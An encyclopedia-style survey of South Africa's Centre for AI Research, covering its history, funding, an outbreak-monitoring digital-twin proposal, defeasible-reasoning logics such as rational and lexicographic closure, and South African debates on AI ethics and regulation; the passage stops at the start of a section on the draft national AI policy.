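# South Africa's Centre for AI Research and academic AI ethics in South Africa

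## The Centre for AI Research and the institutions around it

The Centre for AI Research (CAIR) is a national network of research groups at South African universities, with no single laboratory. Its researchers work for their own universities and belong to CAIR through their groups. A directorate at the University of Cape Town (UCT) runs the network, and the national science department pays for most of it. The groups' subjects include formal logic, speech and the ethics of AI. Philosophers in CAIR and elsewhere in the country write about what responsible AI would require. Some of them start from ubuntu, a southern African ethic according to which a person becomes fully a person through relationships with others.

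Bruce Watson, who chairs the Stellenbosch division, told CNN in 2023 that African laboratories had to do their own research because the rest of the world would not supply AI that fits African problems (NITheCS, *Harnessing AI to solve African problems*). Deshen Moodley, one of CAIR's two founders, has put more emphasis on the number of researchers. Langtry (2021), in *Assoc Prof Moodley joins ICA on intelligence and artificial intelligence*, reports his view that South Africa does well compared with other sub-Saharan countries but lags far behind the world's leaders, partly because its AI research community is much smaller. One reason for a national network is that it lets a department with only a few AI researchers belong to a larger group.

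### From one university to nine

Moodley and Tommie Meyer, both computer scientists, started CAIR in November 2011 as a joint venture of their institutions, with Meyer as director and Moodley as deputy. Meyer headed a research group at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), the state research body, and Moodley was a senior lecturer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in Durban. The CSIR announced that the centre would launch on 9 November at the university's Westville campus and called it one of the largest of its kind in Africa. The founders had already held a spring school for master's students that September.

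Their stated aims were to do theoretical and applied research and to train more researchers. One of the first groups worked on knowledge representation, the branch of AI in which knowledge is written as explicit statements that a program can draw conclusions from. Another, the Health Enterprise Architecture Laboratory, existed before it joined. Meyer hoped for combined approaches. For instance, software might turn video footage into formal descriptions of a scene, and an emergency service could reason from them during a disaster. The CSIR did not include ethics among the subjects it announced, but by 2020 CAIR had an ethics group at the University of Pretoria, led by the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. She credited CAIR with giving her the room to develop the field in South Africa.

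According to the University of Pretoria, four more universities (Cape Town, North-West, Pretoria and Stellenbosch) joined the network in 2015, and the CSIR took on a coordinating role. The network launched nationally in May 2016.

Sources put the number of universities in CAIR at five, six, eight or nine, mostly because they date from different times. Five was correct after the 2015 expansion, and people repeated it for years. Blade Nzimande still used it in *Education World Forum Ministerial Exchange Session on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated speech from his time as minister of higher education and science. In April 2020, the University of Pretoria counted nine groups at six universities in *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020), with the University of the Western Cape as the new member. In May 2021, the University of Cape Town listed nine established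 and two emerging groups at eight universities in *Assoc Prof Moodley to join ICA #4 on Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The figure of nine comes from 2025, when Nzimande, by then minister of science, technology and innovation, answered a question in Parliament. The fullest account of his reply is Hipolito's *South Africa invests $27M in AI, blockchain research infrastructure*, which reports 12 groups and names all nine universities: the six above plus Johannesburg, Limpopo and Sol Plaatje. Hipolito writes on cryptocurrency and stocks for a trading website, but Nzimande gave the same totals in a television interview that August, according to Paoli's *Nzimande wants coordinated AI adoption across higher education institutions*. Chiwewe and Marivate's *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* used the earlier figure of eight in February 2025, relying on CAIR's website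 from 2024, and TechCabal's *Built for us, by us* repeated it in December, when it was out of date.

The groups work on knowledge representation and reasoning, computational logic, probabilistic modelling, machine learning foundations, machine learning applications, adaptive and cognitive systems, cybersecurity, AI for development, and AI ethics. Hipolito adds two recent groups, Swarm Intelligence at Sol Plaatje and Speech Technologies at Limpopo, which brings the total to eleven. The list in the UCT AI Initiative's *AI at the Edge* also includes computational intelligence, which is probably the twelfth.

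Meyer and Moodley now co-direct the network from UCT, where Meyer's group studies how to reason with rules that have exceptions. Both hold national research chairs there, Meyer's in symbolic AI and Moodley's in AI systems. UCT News' *UCT scholars awarded SARChI chairs in ocean modelling and symbolic AI* (2025) reports that Meyer is one of three South African computer scientists with the top rating from the National Research Foundation, the state's research funder.

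### Who pays for it

CAIR's main funder has always been the national science department, which has changed its name twice since 2015. It is much harder to establish how much CAIR itself receives. The reported figure is R484 million over four years, a little over $27 million. iAfrica describes this as funding for both CAIR and a programme called Foundational Digital Capabilities Research, while Hipolito says the department put the money into the programme, which includes CAIR.

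R484 million is not CAIR's budget on either reading, so dividing it by twelve research groups would give a meaningless figure. The department started the programme with the CSIR in 2021 and planned for it to last ten years. Chiwewe and Marivate list six fields that it supports. One combines AI with robotics and cybernetics, and the others include cloud computing, quantum computing, and blockchain with cybersecurity. The CSIR's network systems group exhibited work from the programme at the 2024 meeting of South Africa's main AI conference.

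The yearly figures have the same limitation. The programme's allocation for 2025/26 was R98.5 million, below the four-year average of R121 million. In May 2026 Nzimande told Parliament that his department had invested R122 million in that same financial year, presumably because he was also counting computing and network infrastructure. For scale, the department's whole budget for 2026/27 is R10.4 billion. The Parliament of South Africa's *Proceedings of Mini Plenary Session* (2026) records that T. S. Mjadu asked in the National Assembly where the major investment in computing infrastructure and the support for young researchers were, and warned that without them AI would remain "just a nice idea written in documents". L. S. Makhubela of the African National Congress, who supported the budget, pointed out that the country spends about 0.61% of its gross domestic product on research and development,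 below the target of 1.5%.

In the August 2025 interview, Nzimande named CAIR among the department's AI projects and announced that these were being extended to all 26 public universities. Paoli's report gives no timetable or budget, and it leaves open whether every university would get a CAIR group or only a share in AI training and tools. A group at every university would nearly triple the network, which now covers nine. The universities also start from very unequal positions. SAnews' *Nzimande urges research funding beyond leading universities* (2026) reports his disclosure in September 2026 that about 63% of National Research Foundation money goes to the ten universities that produce the most research, and that top-output universities host 83% of the national research chairs. CAIR already has groups at Limpopo and Sol Plaatje, which are outside the universities that usually receive most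 of the support. Sol Plaatje, a young university in the Northern Cape, has just received its first research chair. The department is also setting up a national doctoral training hub for AI and machine learning.

### An applied project: outbreaks and digital twins

Moodley's laboratory provides an example of CAIR's technical work applied to a social problem. *Re-imagining health and well-being in low resource African settings* (Moodley and Seebregts, 2023) examines the case of a public health emergency operations centre, where officials watch for outbreaks of disease and decide how to respond. Christopher Seebregts works at Jembi Health Systems in Cape Town as well as in CAIR. The paper begins with the problem of scattered data. Government departments hold records of births and deaths, clinic data, maps and environmental readings in separate systems, and some of the material is still on paper.

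They propose an AI system that works alongside a "digital twin", a virtual model with live, two-way links to the thing it models. Here the twin would be a three-dimensional model of the physical world, including how people in it behave and interact. The design has three layers:

1. In the monitoring layer, software labels incoming data with the help of ontologies (formal vocabularies that fix what each term means and how terms relate), merges the data and places them in the 3D model. An observation has to be consistent with everything else happening there.
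2. In the situation analysis layer, the system works out what is going on now and what may follow. It uses rules, neural networks and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached.
3. In the augmentation layer, the system looks for patterns that nobody has described yet and tries to explain them. If no existing explanation fits, it simulates possible causes in the twin and puts the candidate theories in front of the health official, who can rank them or add others.

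Moodley calls the approach "augmented AI", meaning that the system should amplify human thinking, not replace it. The system therefore keeps a model of the official's beliefs and goals, separate from its model of the physical world, and must be able to explain its conclusions when asked, in reasoning the official can follow. Ordinary ontology languages are a weakness in this design because they don't handle uncertainty well, or conclusions that later information overturns. Meyer's group works on a closely related problem through logic.

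Moodley and Seebregts propose two ways to deal with scarce resources. Where African clinical data sets are small, they suggest training a model on large foreign data sets first and then adjusting it on local data. They also favour a "middle-out" arrangement for running the platform, in which a national government sets the standards and overall direction while each participating organisation manages its own systems.

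This position paper proposes a design, and Moodley and Seebregts report no working system and no trial in an outbreak. They had already combined two of its components, ontologies and Bayesian networks, in four South African studies, one of which analysed the risk that tuberculosis patients would not keep to their treatment. They give the ethical implications of the approach a single sentence near the end. That is thin for a system that would model the behaviour of whole populations, which calls for discussion of consent and surveillance.

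### SACAIR, where the philosophers and computer scientists meet

CAIR brings technical and ethical research together mostly through the Southern African Conference for AI Research (SACAIR), an affiliated conference that has run since 2019 and accepts both kinds of paper. The theme of the seventh conference, in 2026, was "Power, Justice, and the Governance of AI". It was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December in KwaZulu-Natal, and the host was the University of KwaZulu-Natal, CAIR's first home. *2nd CFP Southern African Conference for AI Research SACAIR 2026* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026) lists the venue as the Capital Zimbali Resort. The programme opened with a student "unconference", followed by a day of tutorials and workshops and three days of papers.

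How far the disciplines mix depends on how papers are reviewed. *Call for Papers* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026) sets out four tracks: computer science, information systems, philosophy and law, and interdisciplinary work. Computer scientists review the first and information systems researchers the second, while reviewers from the humanities or law assess papers on machine ethics. Only the philosophy and law track also accepts extended abstracts, which must be at least 1,500 words, but only full papers can appear in the proceedings. Authors in the interdisciplinary track must explain in writing why their paper belongs there, and the organisers use that explanation to find suitable reviewers.

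At SACAIR, a logician and an ethicist can speak at the same meeting and publish in the same volume without having to persuade each other's reviewers. This protects standards, because proofs are refereed by people who can read them. It also means that most papers face no criticism from the other field before publication, and that collaboration between the fields depends mostly on the fourth track. Researchers also have a practical incentive to publish at SACAIR. The best full papers are meant for a Springer series that the higher education department accredits as a journal, and papers in the second, online volume also qualify for the department's research subsidy.

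### Other South African centres

CAIR is easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa, a separate body under a different ministry. The communications department set up the institute on 30 November 2022 with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology (University of Johannesburg, *South Africa’s new National Artificial Intelligence Institute can help transform our economy*), and intended it as an "innovation engine" for government and business. A joint centre for AI skills with China may follow. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre*, reported on 30 November that preparatory work had begun.

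Several universities have their own centres, which share some people with CAIR. UCT is the most active. Its AI Initiative and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). In March 2026 UCT announced a computing cluster for African AI researchers. The cluster is relevant to the question Mjadu asked in Parliament two months later, but its funding is foreign. The UCT AI Initiative's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes the cluster as part of a £58 million programme that the British government and Canada's International Development Research Centre jointly fund. UCT's EthicsLab works separately on the ethics of new health technologies.

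Philosophers at Stellenbosch work on AI in the Unit for the Ethics of Technology. The university also hosts the Data and AI Ethics for Africa Public Square, a forum for setting a research agenda on ethical problems that arise in African settings. Pretoria's African Institute for Data Science and AI (AfriDSAI), where Ruttkamp-Bloem is a senior fellow, focuses on the shortage of African data. One of its projects translates research abstracts into languages such as isiZulu and Sepedi, using both human and machine translation. The MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, led by Benjamin Rosman, brings together researchers on artificial and natural intelligence. GRT's *Resource Registry* lists ethics and policy as part of the institute's work.

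Two bodies outside the universities work closer to government. Research ICT Africa, an institute in Cape Town, studies digital policy across the continent, and the Academy of Science of South Africa has an AI Forum.

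## How CAIR's logicians handle rules that have exceptions

Most people would agree that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. A computer that reasons in classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, would conclude from these three statements that there are no penguins, because any penguin would have to both fly and not fly. The program would not report an error, because the statements are consistent if no penguins exist.

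Adding a fourth statement doesn't help, because classical logic is monotonic: new information never removes an old conclusion. But in everyday reasoning, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird expects Tweety to fly, then drops that expectation on learning that Tweety is a penguin, without changing their mind about birds in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes this as inferring what has happened, or will happen, from what normally happens. A defeasible rule typically holds but allows exceptions. Meyer works on such rules with his students and co-authors in a framework called KLM, after its inventors' initials.

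### "Typically" as "in the most normal cases"

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) proposed a precise meaning for "if a, normally b", written here as a |∼ b. A reasoner orders all possible situations from more normal to less normal, and a |∼ b holds if b is true in all of the most normal situations where a is true. "Birds typically fly" is therefore a claim about only the most normal situations involving birds. Penguins belong to less normal situations, so the rule can hold whether or not they fly.

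They also asked which patterns of inference any sensible notion of "typically" should obey, and stated them as postulates. Three of them are:

- **And:** if a |∼ b and a |∼ c, then a |∼ (b ∧ c). Two things that one may expect separately, one may expect together.
- **Or:** if a |∼ c and b |∼ c, then (a ∨ b) |∼ c. If c is what to expect given a, and also what to expect given b, then it is what to expect on learning that at least one of them is true.
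- **Cautious Monotonicity:** if a |∼ b and a |∼ c, then (a ∧ b) |∼ c. Learning something that one already expected should not upset one's other expectations.

Their example for the last postulate is someone who expects rain tonight and also expects Fireball to win tomorrow's horse race. If it does rain, that person should still expect Fireball to win.

Kraus and colleagues deliberately left out two familiar patterns of inference. Transitivity would lead from "penguins are typically birds" and "birds typically fly" to "penguins typically fly". Contraposition would turn every a |∼ b into "not b typically implies not a". They proved that adding either one to their other postulates would restore full monotonicity, and with it the penguin problem.

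The postulates alone yield rather little. From "birds typically fly" it doesn't follow that green birds typically fly, because a reasoner could consistently regard green birds as abnormal. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor (1992) wanted a further principle, Rational Monotonicity: if a |∼ c, and a does not typically imply "not b", then (a ∧ b) |∼ c. If the rules don't imply that birds are typically not green, learning that a bird is green should not change the conclusion that it typically flies. Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting only what holds in every ordering that obeys this principle yields exactly what the weaker postulates already gave. A reasoner therefore has to pick one ordering. Their choice, rational closure, treats every situation as being as normal as the rules permit.

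### Ranking the rules

Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026), in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, present rational closure as two algorithms. BaseRank sorts the rules from general to exceptional, and a query step then uses the ranking to answer questions. Take four statements:

- Birds typically fly.
- Birds typically have wings.
- Every penguin is a bird.
- Penguins typically do not fly.

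BaseRank works as follows:

1. Replace each "typically" with a plain "if … then", so that ordinary logic applies.
2. Look at the condition of each rule (the part after "if"). If the current rules together imply that nothing satisfies it, the condition is exceptional.
3. Give the rules with unexceptional conditions the current rank, starting at 0. Carry the others into the next round and repeat.
4. Stop when a round removes no rule. Whatever remains gets infinite rank.

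In the first round, "bird" is unexceptional, since there can be a bird that flies, has wings and is not a penguin. "Penguin" is exceptional because the four statements in their plain form imply that no penguins exist, as shown at the start of this section. The two bird rules therefore get rank 0 and are removed before the second round. Without them, nothing implies that penguins fly, so the penguin rule gets rank 1.

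In KLM, the strict statement "every penguin is a bird" is equivalent to "a penguin that is not a bird typically implies a contradiction". A penguin that is not a bird is impossible in every round, so the statement is never removed.

| Rank | Statements |
|---|---|
| Infinite | Every penguin is a bird |
| 1 | Penguins typically do not fly |
| 0 | Birds typically fly; birds typically have wings |

To find out whether *a* |∼ *b* follows, the query step checks whether all the rules together make *a* impossible. If they do, it discards the lowest rank of rules and checks again, until *a* is possible. It then tests whether the remaining rules imply "if *a* then *b*" in ordinary logic.

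When the question is "do penguins typically fly?", the full set of rules implies that penguins can't exist, so the method discards the rules at rank 0. The remaining rules allow penguins and imply that they don't fly. When the question is about birds in general, the method doesn't need to discard any rules, and it concludes that birds typically fly. Lehmann and Magidor show that irrelevant details don't change these conclusions, so green birds typically fly and black penguins typically don't.

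Exceptions can have exceptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics*, a 2019 paper from a group that includes CAIR's Stellenbosch division, illustrates this with tax rules. Students do not get tax invoices, employed students do, and employed students who are also parents do not. BaseRank puts these three rules at ranks 0, 1 and 2. The paper's main contribution is to extend the KLM approach to description logics, the family of formal languages behind many ontologies. Moodley and Seebregts found this kind of language inadequate for their outbreak system.

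### The penguins lose their wings

Rational closure has a well-known weakness that logicians call the drowning problem. Because penguins are abnormal in one respect, they lose everything they would otherwise inherit from birds, including properties unrelated to the exception. When the query step discards rank 0 to accommodate penguins, it discards the rule about wings along with the rule about flying. Neither of the two remaining statements concerns wings, so "penguins typically have wings" does not follow.

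Lehmann and Magidor knew about this and defended it with a different example. Suppose that most Swedes are tall and blond, and that Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure gives no reason to expect Jon to be blond. They argued that this caution is right because omissions are easy to fix. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, someone can add that rule. But if the system had assumed so from the start and only half of short Swedes turned out to be blond, no available rule would remove the conclusion, since "most short Swedes are not blond" would also be false.

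The argument works for Jon's hair but is less convincing for penguins, because somebody would have to restate every ordinary fact about birds for each exceptional kind of bird. Lehmann and Magidor held that a reasonable system should accept everything in rational closure and might accept more, but they left open how to get more inheritance.

Lehmann (1995), in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, offered an answer, lexicographic closure, and tested it on winged penguins. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues had arrived at the same construction independently in 1993. It gives up individual rules where rational closure gives up whole ranks. Given a penguin, at least one of the three defeasible rules has to go:

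- Dropping "birds typically fly" costs one rule of rank 0.
- Dropping "penguins typically do not fly" costs one rule of rank 1.

Losing a higher-ranked rule counts as worse than losing any number of lower-ranked ones, so the method drops the flying rule and keeps the wing rule. It follows that penguins typically have wings.

The method can also handle rules that genuinely conflict. *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies* (2018) uses the example of working students. Students are typically young and typically pay no taxes, while employees typically do pay taxes. The two tax rules have the same rank, so dropping either one is equally good. Lexicographic closure keeps only the conclusions that hold whichever rule is dropped, so it concludes that working students are typically young but leaves open whether they typically pay taxes.

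But the result depends on how the rules are written. If the two bird rules are combined into one, "birds typically fly and have wings", the conclusion that penguins have wings is lost again, because the method can only keep or drop the combined rule as a whole. Both versions state the same facts about birds. Anyone writing rules for such a system has to think about which facts should be able to fail separately.

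### A faster program for rational closure

Rational closure takes fairly little computation by the standards of this field. Lehmann and Magidor showed that n rules require at most on the order of n² checks of whether a set of statements rules out another statement. Dennison and colleagues rewrote the two algorithms in answer set programming, a style of programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver searches for one.

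Their version of BaseRank fixes strict rules at infinity and allows the solver to give each defeasible rule any rank. It rejects every assignment in which the consequences at some rank contradict each other, then selects the lowest ranks among the assignments that remain. For a query, the solver finds the lowest rank at which the query's condition is still possible when only the rules from that rank upwards are kept. They proved that both parts give the same answers as the original algorithms.

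They then compared its speed with that of InfOCF, an existing solver written in Python. The tests, run on a MacBook Air with 2,000 trials, used sets of 25 to 325 rules in steps of 25. At 325 rules, the new program took about 0.011 seconds on average and InfOCF about 0.12 seconds. Each additional rule added roughly twelve times as much running time to InfOCF as to the new program. The tests went no higher because InfOCF stopped with a recursion error on larger sets.

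A tenfold speedup is useful, but the comparison is narrow. Every query was a rule already in the set, which is about the easiest kind of question. The new program's times came from its solver's own statistics and InfOCF's from a Python timer, so they may not cover quite the same work. Both programs finished in a fraction of a second, so the difference would matter mostly for much larger sets of rules, which were not tested here.

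The program also accepts only rules and queries with a single item or its negation on each side. It can handle the penguin example but not "employed students who are also parents", which joins three conditions with "and". Dennison and colleagues list support for more complex statements as future work, along with lexicographic closure, which they expect to require changes only to the ranking part of the program.

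### Several points of view: the tomato case

The work described so far assumes one set of rules and one idea of what is normal, but in practice people disagree about both. Standpoint logic, which Sebastian Rudolph of Dresden and Lucía Gómez Álvarez introduced, can represent conflicting points of view without becoming inconsistent. *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph, June 2026) combines it with KLM, so that each point of view can contain rules with exceptions.

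Their example is a nineteenth-century American court case. Imported fruit was exempt from tax and vegetables were not, so the court had to decide which of the two a tomato was. There are three standpoints:

- **Botanical (B):** tomatoes are fruits, and all fruits are vegetables. In symbols, □B(tomato → fruit) and □B(fruit → vegetable), where □B means "on every reading of the botanical standpoint".
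- **Culinary (C):** vegetables are the savoury crops and fruits the sweet ones. Tomatoes are typically savoury, □C(tomato |∼ savoury), and fruits and vegetables are typically distinct.
- **Legal (L):** the law follows the culinary standpoint, written L ⪯ C, and adds that no vegetable is a fruit, with no exceptions.

Combining the botanical and legal statements in a single classical list would create a worse version of the penguin problem. The list would imply that every fruit is a vegetable and that no vegetable is a fruit, so there could be no fruits, including tomatoes. Standpoint logic keeps the statements apart by labelling them.

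To find out what the law implies about tomatoes, one combines the legal statements with the culinary ones that the law inherits, and leaves out the botanical ones. Tomatoes are typically savoury, savoury crops are vegetables, and vegetables are not fruits, so in law tomatoes are typically vegetables. The word "typically" is still needed because the culinary standpoint allows for an unusual tomato that is both a fruit and a vegetable.

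The same procedure explains the main result about computational complexity. A question about what a standpoint holds without reservation becomes one ordinary KLM question about the statements collected for it, and collecting them is quick. A question about what a standpoint merely allows becomes several such questions. Leisegang and colleagues proved that checking what follows therefore stays in the same complexity class as it does without standpoints. For the basic KLM postulates, the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as checking whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic is always true. They proved the corresponding result for rational and lexicographic closure. These are worst-case results, and even without standpoints, no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. The results also depend on a limited language, in which one cannot deny a defeasible rule or say that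 one of two rules holds.

In the tomato logic, the link between the legal and the culinary standpoint is strict. A companion paper by Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2026), *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic*, relaxes this. Its example is engineers, who mostly follow physics but usually treat gravity as a constant, whereas physics treats it as variable. If the engineering standpoint had to inherit everything in the physics standpoint, these statements would contradict each other, but they are consistent if engineering only *typically* follows physics. The basic KLM notion of consequence is too weak here, because "physics typically accepts Newton's laws" and "Newton's laws typically make gravity variable" do not together imply that physics typically treats gravity as variable. The paper therefore uses rational and lexicographic closure for a large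 part of the language.

### Do people reason this way?

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor justified their postulates with examples such as Fireball and asked readers to agree. *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, a 2020 SACAIR conference paper by Baker, Denny and colleagues, reports a survey of people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers received thirty responses and rejected one because the participant had submitted twice. Participants saw premises and a proposed conclusion, said whether they accepted it, and explained why. Each reasoning pattern was meant to appear in a concrete form, such as a story about homework or the weather, and in an abstract form with letters. A pattern passed if at least half the participants accepted it in both forms.

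| Pattern | Accepted, concrete | Accepted, abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Or | 76% | 59% |
| Cautious Monotonicity | 72% | under 50% |
| Left Logical Equivalence (equivalent conditions have the same consequences) | 55% | under 50% |
| Rational Monotonicity | 72% | 7% |
| Transitivity | 72% | 66% |
| Contraposition | 17% | 41% |

The finding that only one of five KLM postulates passed makes people look further from the logic than the data warrant. Two of the five, And and Right Weakening (whatever follows logically from an expectation is also to be expected), had no chance to pass. The researchers had to discard a question for each because its conclusion contained the word "some", which the postulates do not. The sample was also small. The 59% for Or is 17 of 29 people, a result that coin tosses could easily produce. The researchers call the 50% threshold arbitrary and ask for a larger sample.

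The participants' acceptance of Transitivity seems to be weaker evidence against rational closure than against KLM, which rejects Transitivity. Given only "a typically implies b" and "b typically implies c", rational closure yields "a typically implies c" and withdraws it only when an exception turns up. A participant who knew of no exception and said yes was therefore reasoning in line with rational closure. The results for Contraposition are harder to reconcile with it. From a single rule such as "birds typically fly", rational closure yields "things that don't fly are typically not birds", but only 5 of the 29 participants accepted the concrete version of that pattern.

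Baker (2022) calls the earlier percentages a "rudimentary measure" in *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, a master's thesis that Meyer supervised and CAIR helped to fund. Baker's follow-up experiments instead concern belief revision, where new information shows that an old belief was wrong, and belief update, where the world itself has changed. Participants judged the premises and the conclusion of each postulate separately, and Baker then tested statistically whether accepting one went with accepting the other. By this measure, people's answers tended to agree with the postulates. This is mildly encouraging because belief revision is formally a close counterpart of KLM reasoning, but Baker did not test the KLM postulates themselves with the better method.

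How much a mismatch would matter is debatable. Lehmann and Magidor doubted that AI systems should copy people, who are "notoriously bad with statistical information". That is a fair reply if the aim is correct conclusions, but it is less convincing for a system like the outbreak monitor, whose users have to be able to follow its reasoning.

### Where the rules come from

Rational closure makes explanation fairly easy. Anyone who doubts that penguins typically don't fly can look up the rule behind that conclusion, the rule's rank, and the rules the algorithm discarded before reaching it. This comes close to what ethicists call explicability, although the 2026 papers argue for their logics on the basis of expressive power and speed and make no ethical case for them.

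The algorithms don't provide the rules. Lehmann and Magidor expected useful collections of rules to be very large, since the remedy for almost any wrong or missing answer in their framework is to add another rule. They left open where the rules should come from, but suggested that this may differ by field, with some rules resting on causes and others on statistics or conventions of speech. The ranking treats all these rules alike, even though their grounds for saying "typically" are quite different.

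In the tomato case, judges supplied the decisive statement, L ⪯ C, which means that the law follows the cooks. The logic shows what their decision implies for tomatoes and any other typically savoury crop, but not why the law should prefer the cooks to the botanists.

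## From ethical principles to enforceable rules

The judges in the tomato case had the authority to decide whose definition counted, but nobody has that authority over the definition of responsible AI. Companies, governments and international bodies have published lists of principles, such as fairness and transparency, but most of these lists are not binding. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the philosopher who leads CAIR's ethics group, has worked for years on how such principles could affect what people do.

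She got to try out her answers in 2020, when she became chair of the 24 experts whom UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had appointed to draft a global standard on the ethics of AI. Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* reports that she put the lack of such a standard down to AI's complex effects on many sectors and to differences in how ready countries are for it. UNESCO's member states adopted the result, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in November 2021. According to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, she has also chaired UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology and sat on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body.

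### Why principles alone change little

Ruttkamp-Bloem (2020), in *The quest for actionable AI ethics*, started from an awkward observation: ethics guidelines seemed to have no significant effect on how people build and use AI. Her later work on Africa adds an argument about who writes the guidelines. Put together, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Guidelines have so far done little to change practice.
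2. A guideline works only if the people it applies to understand its terms, find them acceptable and have a real part in shaping it.
3. Western terms and approaches dominate AI ethics, and Africans have had little part in the debate.
4. This exclusion is an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers.
5. AI keeps changing, and so does each country's capacity to govern it.
6. AI ethics should therefore be a continuing process, open to everyone affected, and policymakers should draw their regulations from it.

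The argument depends mostly on the claim that people must help shape a guideline. That claim is plausible for voluntary guidelines but much less so for rules with penalties, since plenty of people pay taxes under laws they had no part in writing.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of epistemic injustice and described two forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts it needs to make sense of its own experience. Ruttkamp-Bloem finds both in Africa's exclusion from supposedly global debates about AI. She thinks there is probably also a feedback loop, which she presents as a question for researchers to investigate. For instance, a system that portrays a group badly may strengthen the prejudice that leads listeners to discount the group's experts, who then have less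 influence over the next system.

The charge of injustice needs some care, because being absent from a meeting is different from being disbelieved at one. Some of the absence may have practical causes, such as the difficulty of travelling from Africa to conferences elsewhere, which she wants eased. Travel problems such as visas would need a different remedy from prejudice.

Her best example comes from the UNESCO negotiations. The first draft of the Recommendation included a value called "Living in harmony", meant to reflect ideas from ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. In the adopted text it became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". She calls this a solid compromise but regrets that much of the cultural content disappeared. Even a process with an African chair and an international membership produced fairly standard diplomatic language. This supports her view that participation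 is hard to achieve, and suggests that including people in the negotiations may not be enough.

She proposes drawing on virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that puts character and habit before rules, instead of using a checklist. Under this approach, everyone involved with AI should be able to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. She hopes this will produce "AI ethics capital", the knowledge and skills that shape practitioners' ethical habits and inform a country's guidelines. On this view, ethical competence, like engineering skill, is something a country can be short of.

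### The case for binding law

The UNESCO Recommendation is not a treaty and carries no penalties. One objection is that a voluntary standard binds nobody, and that a standard that keeps changing is hard to follow even for people who want to.

UNESCO has responded by supplying practical tools. Its readiness assessment examines a country's laws, skills and infrastructure, and its ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. In a 2021 UNESCO survey of Africa's needs, 32 countries asked for support in building skills and institutions, 26 for policy advice and 21 for help with setting standards. But the tools only help those willing to use them, and they offer little protection against what Ruttkamp-Bloem and others call ethics dumping, in which technology companies move core operations to countries with weak rules.

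She argues that regulation always seems to lag behind the technology, so ethics should warn of possible harms and show where people need legal protection. She does not propose ethics as a substitute for law, and she insists that cultural interpretations of a principle stay within international law. Her account does not explain how a warning becomes a law that someone enforces.

In her doctoral thesis in commercial law at UCT, completed in 2026, Nokuthula Olorunju argues that South Africa should base binding AI rules on its constitution. According to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026), she compared several approaches to regulation and concluded that no perfect model exists and that countries should start with a framework they can realistically carry out.

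She argues that under self-regulation, organisations tend to choose the principles that already suit them. A company that finds transparency easy and fairness hard can publish a statement about transparency. She thinks only law can solve this problem, and that South African law should start from the constitution because it is supreme over every other law and already protects the rights at risk. The risks she cites include racial and gender bias in lending and employment, mass surveillance, and AI systems not trained on South African data.

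In *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, a newspaper article published that November, Olorunju (2026) argued that the country has enough laws but that they don't fit together. A biased lending system, for example, could concern the credit regulator, the data protection regulator and the Human Rights Commission, and each might leave it to the others. She proposed clarifying each institution's responsibilities and creating an interdisciplinary oversight body, while avoiding duplicate structures. These aims are in tension, because a new body would be another institution whose mandate has to be defined.

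Others conclude from the same uncertainty that the state should not regulate a technology it doesn't yet fully understand. Olorunju replies that rights violations will increase in the meantime. This is a good reply where the harm is familiar, as with discrimination in lending, because lawmakers can forbid the outcome without understanding how the model works. It is weaker for harms that nobody can yet describe, where a badly aimed law might do nothing useful.

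The technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the government's draft policy risked "regulating away" South Africa's place in the global AI economy, because it put governance ahead of investment in infrastructure. The draft proposed seven new institutions, as TechCentral reported in May 2026, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, a National AI Safety Institute and an "AI Insurance Superfund". Even someone who shares Olorunju's concern about overlapping mandates has some reason to agree with Masie, since creating seven new bodies is unlikely to reduce the overlap.

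A third option is to leave AI to the regulators that already supervise sectors such as banking and medicines. The government appeared to have chosen this option. *South African AI policy moves towards approval*, a February 2026 briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a model with several sector regulators and no single AI regulator. Olorunju would also use existing institutions, "all of them", provided that they have the means and clear mandates. She therefore disagrees with the sector model over whether someone should coordinate the regulators and whether they need new binding rules to enforce.

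### A policy with invented references

The draft National AI Policy should have moved this debate forward. Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026. The department of communications and digital technologies published it on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June, but the draft lasted 16 days.

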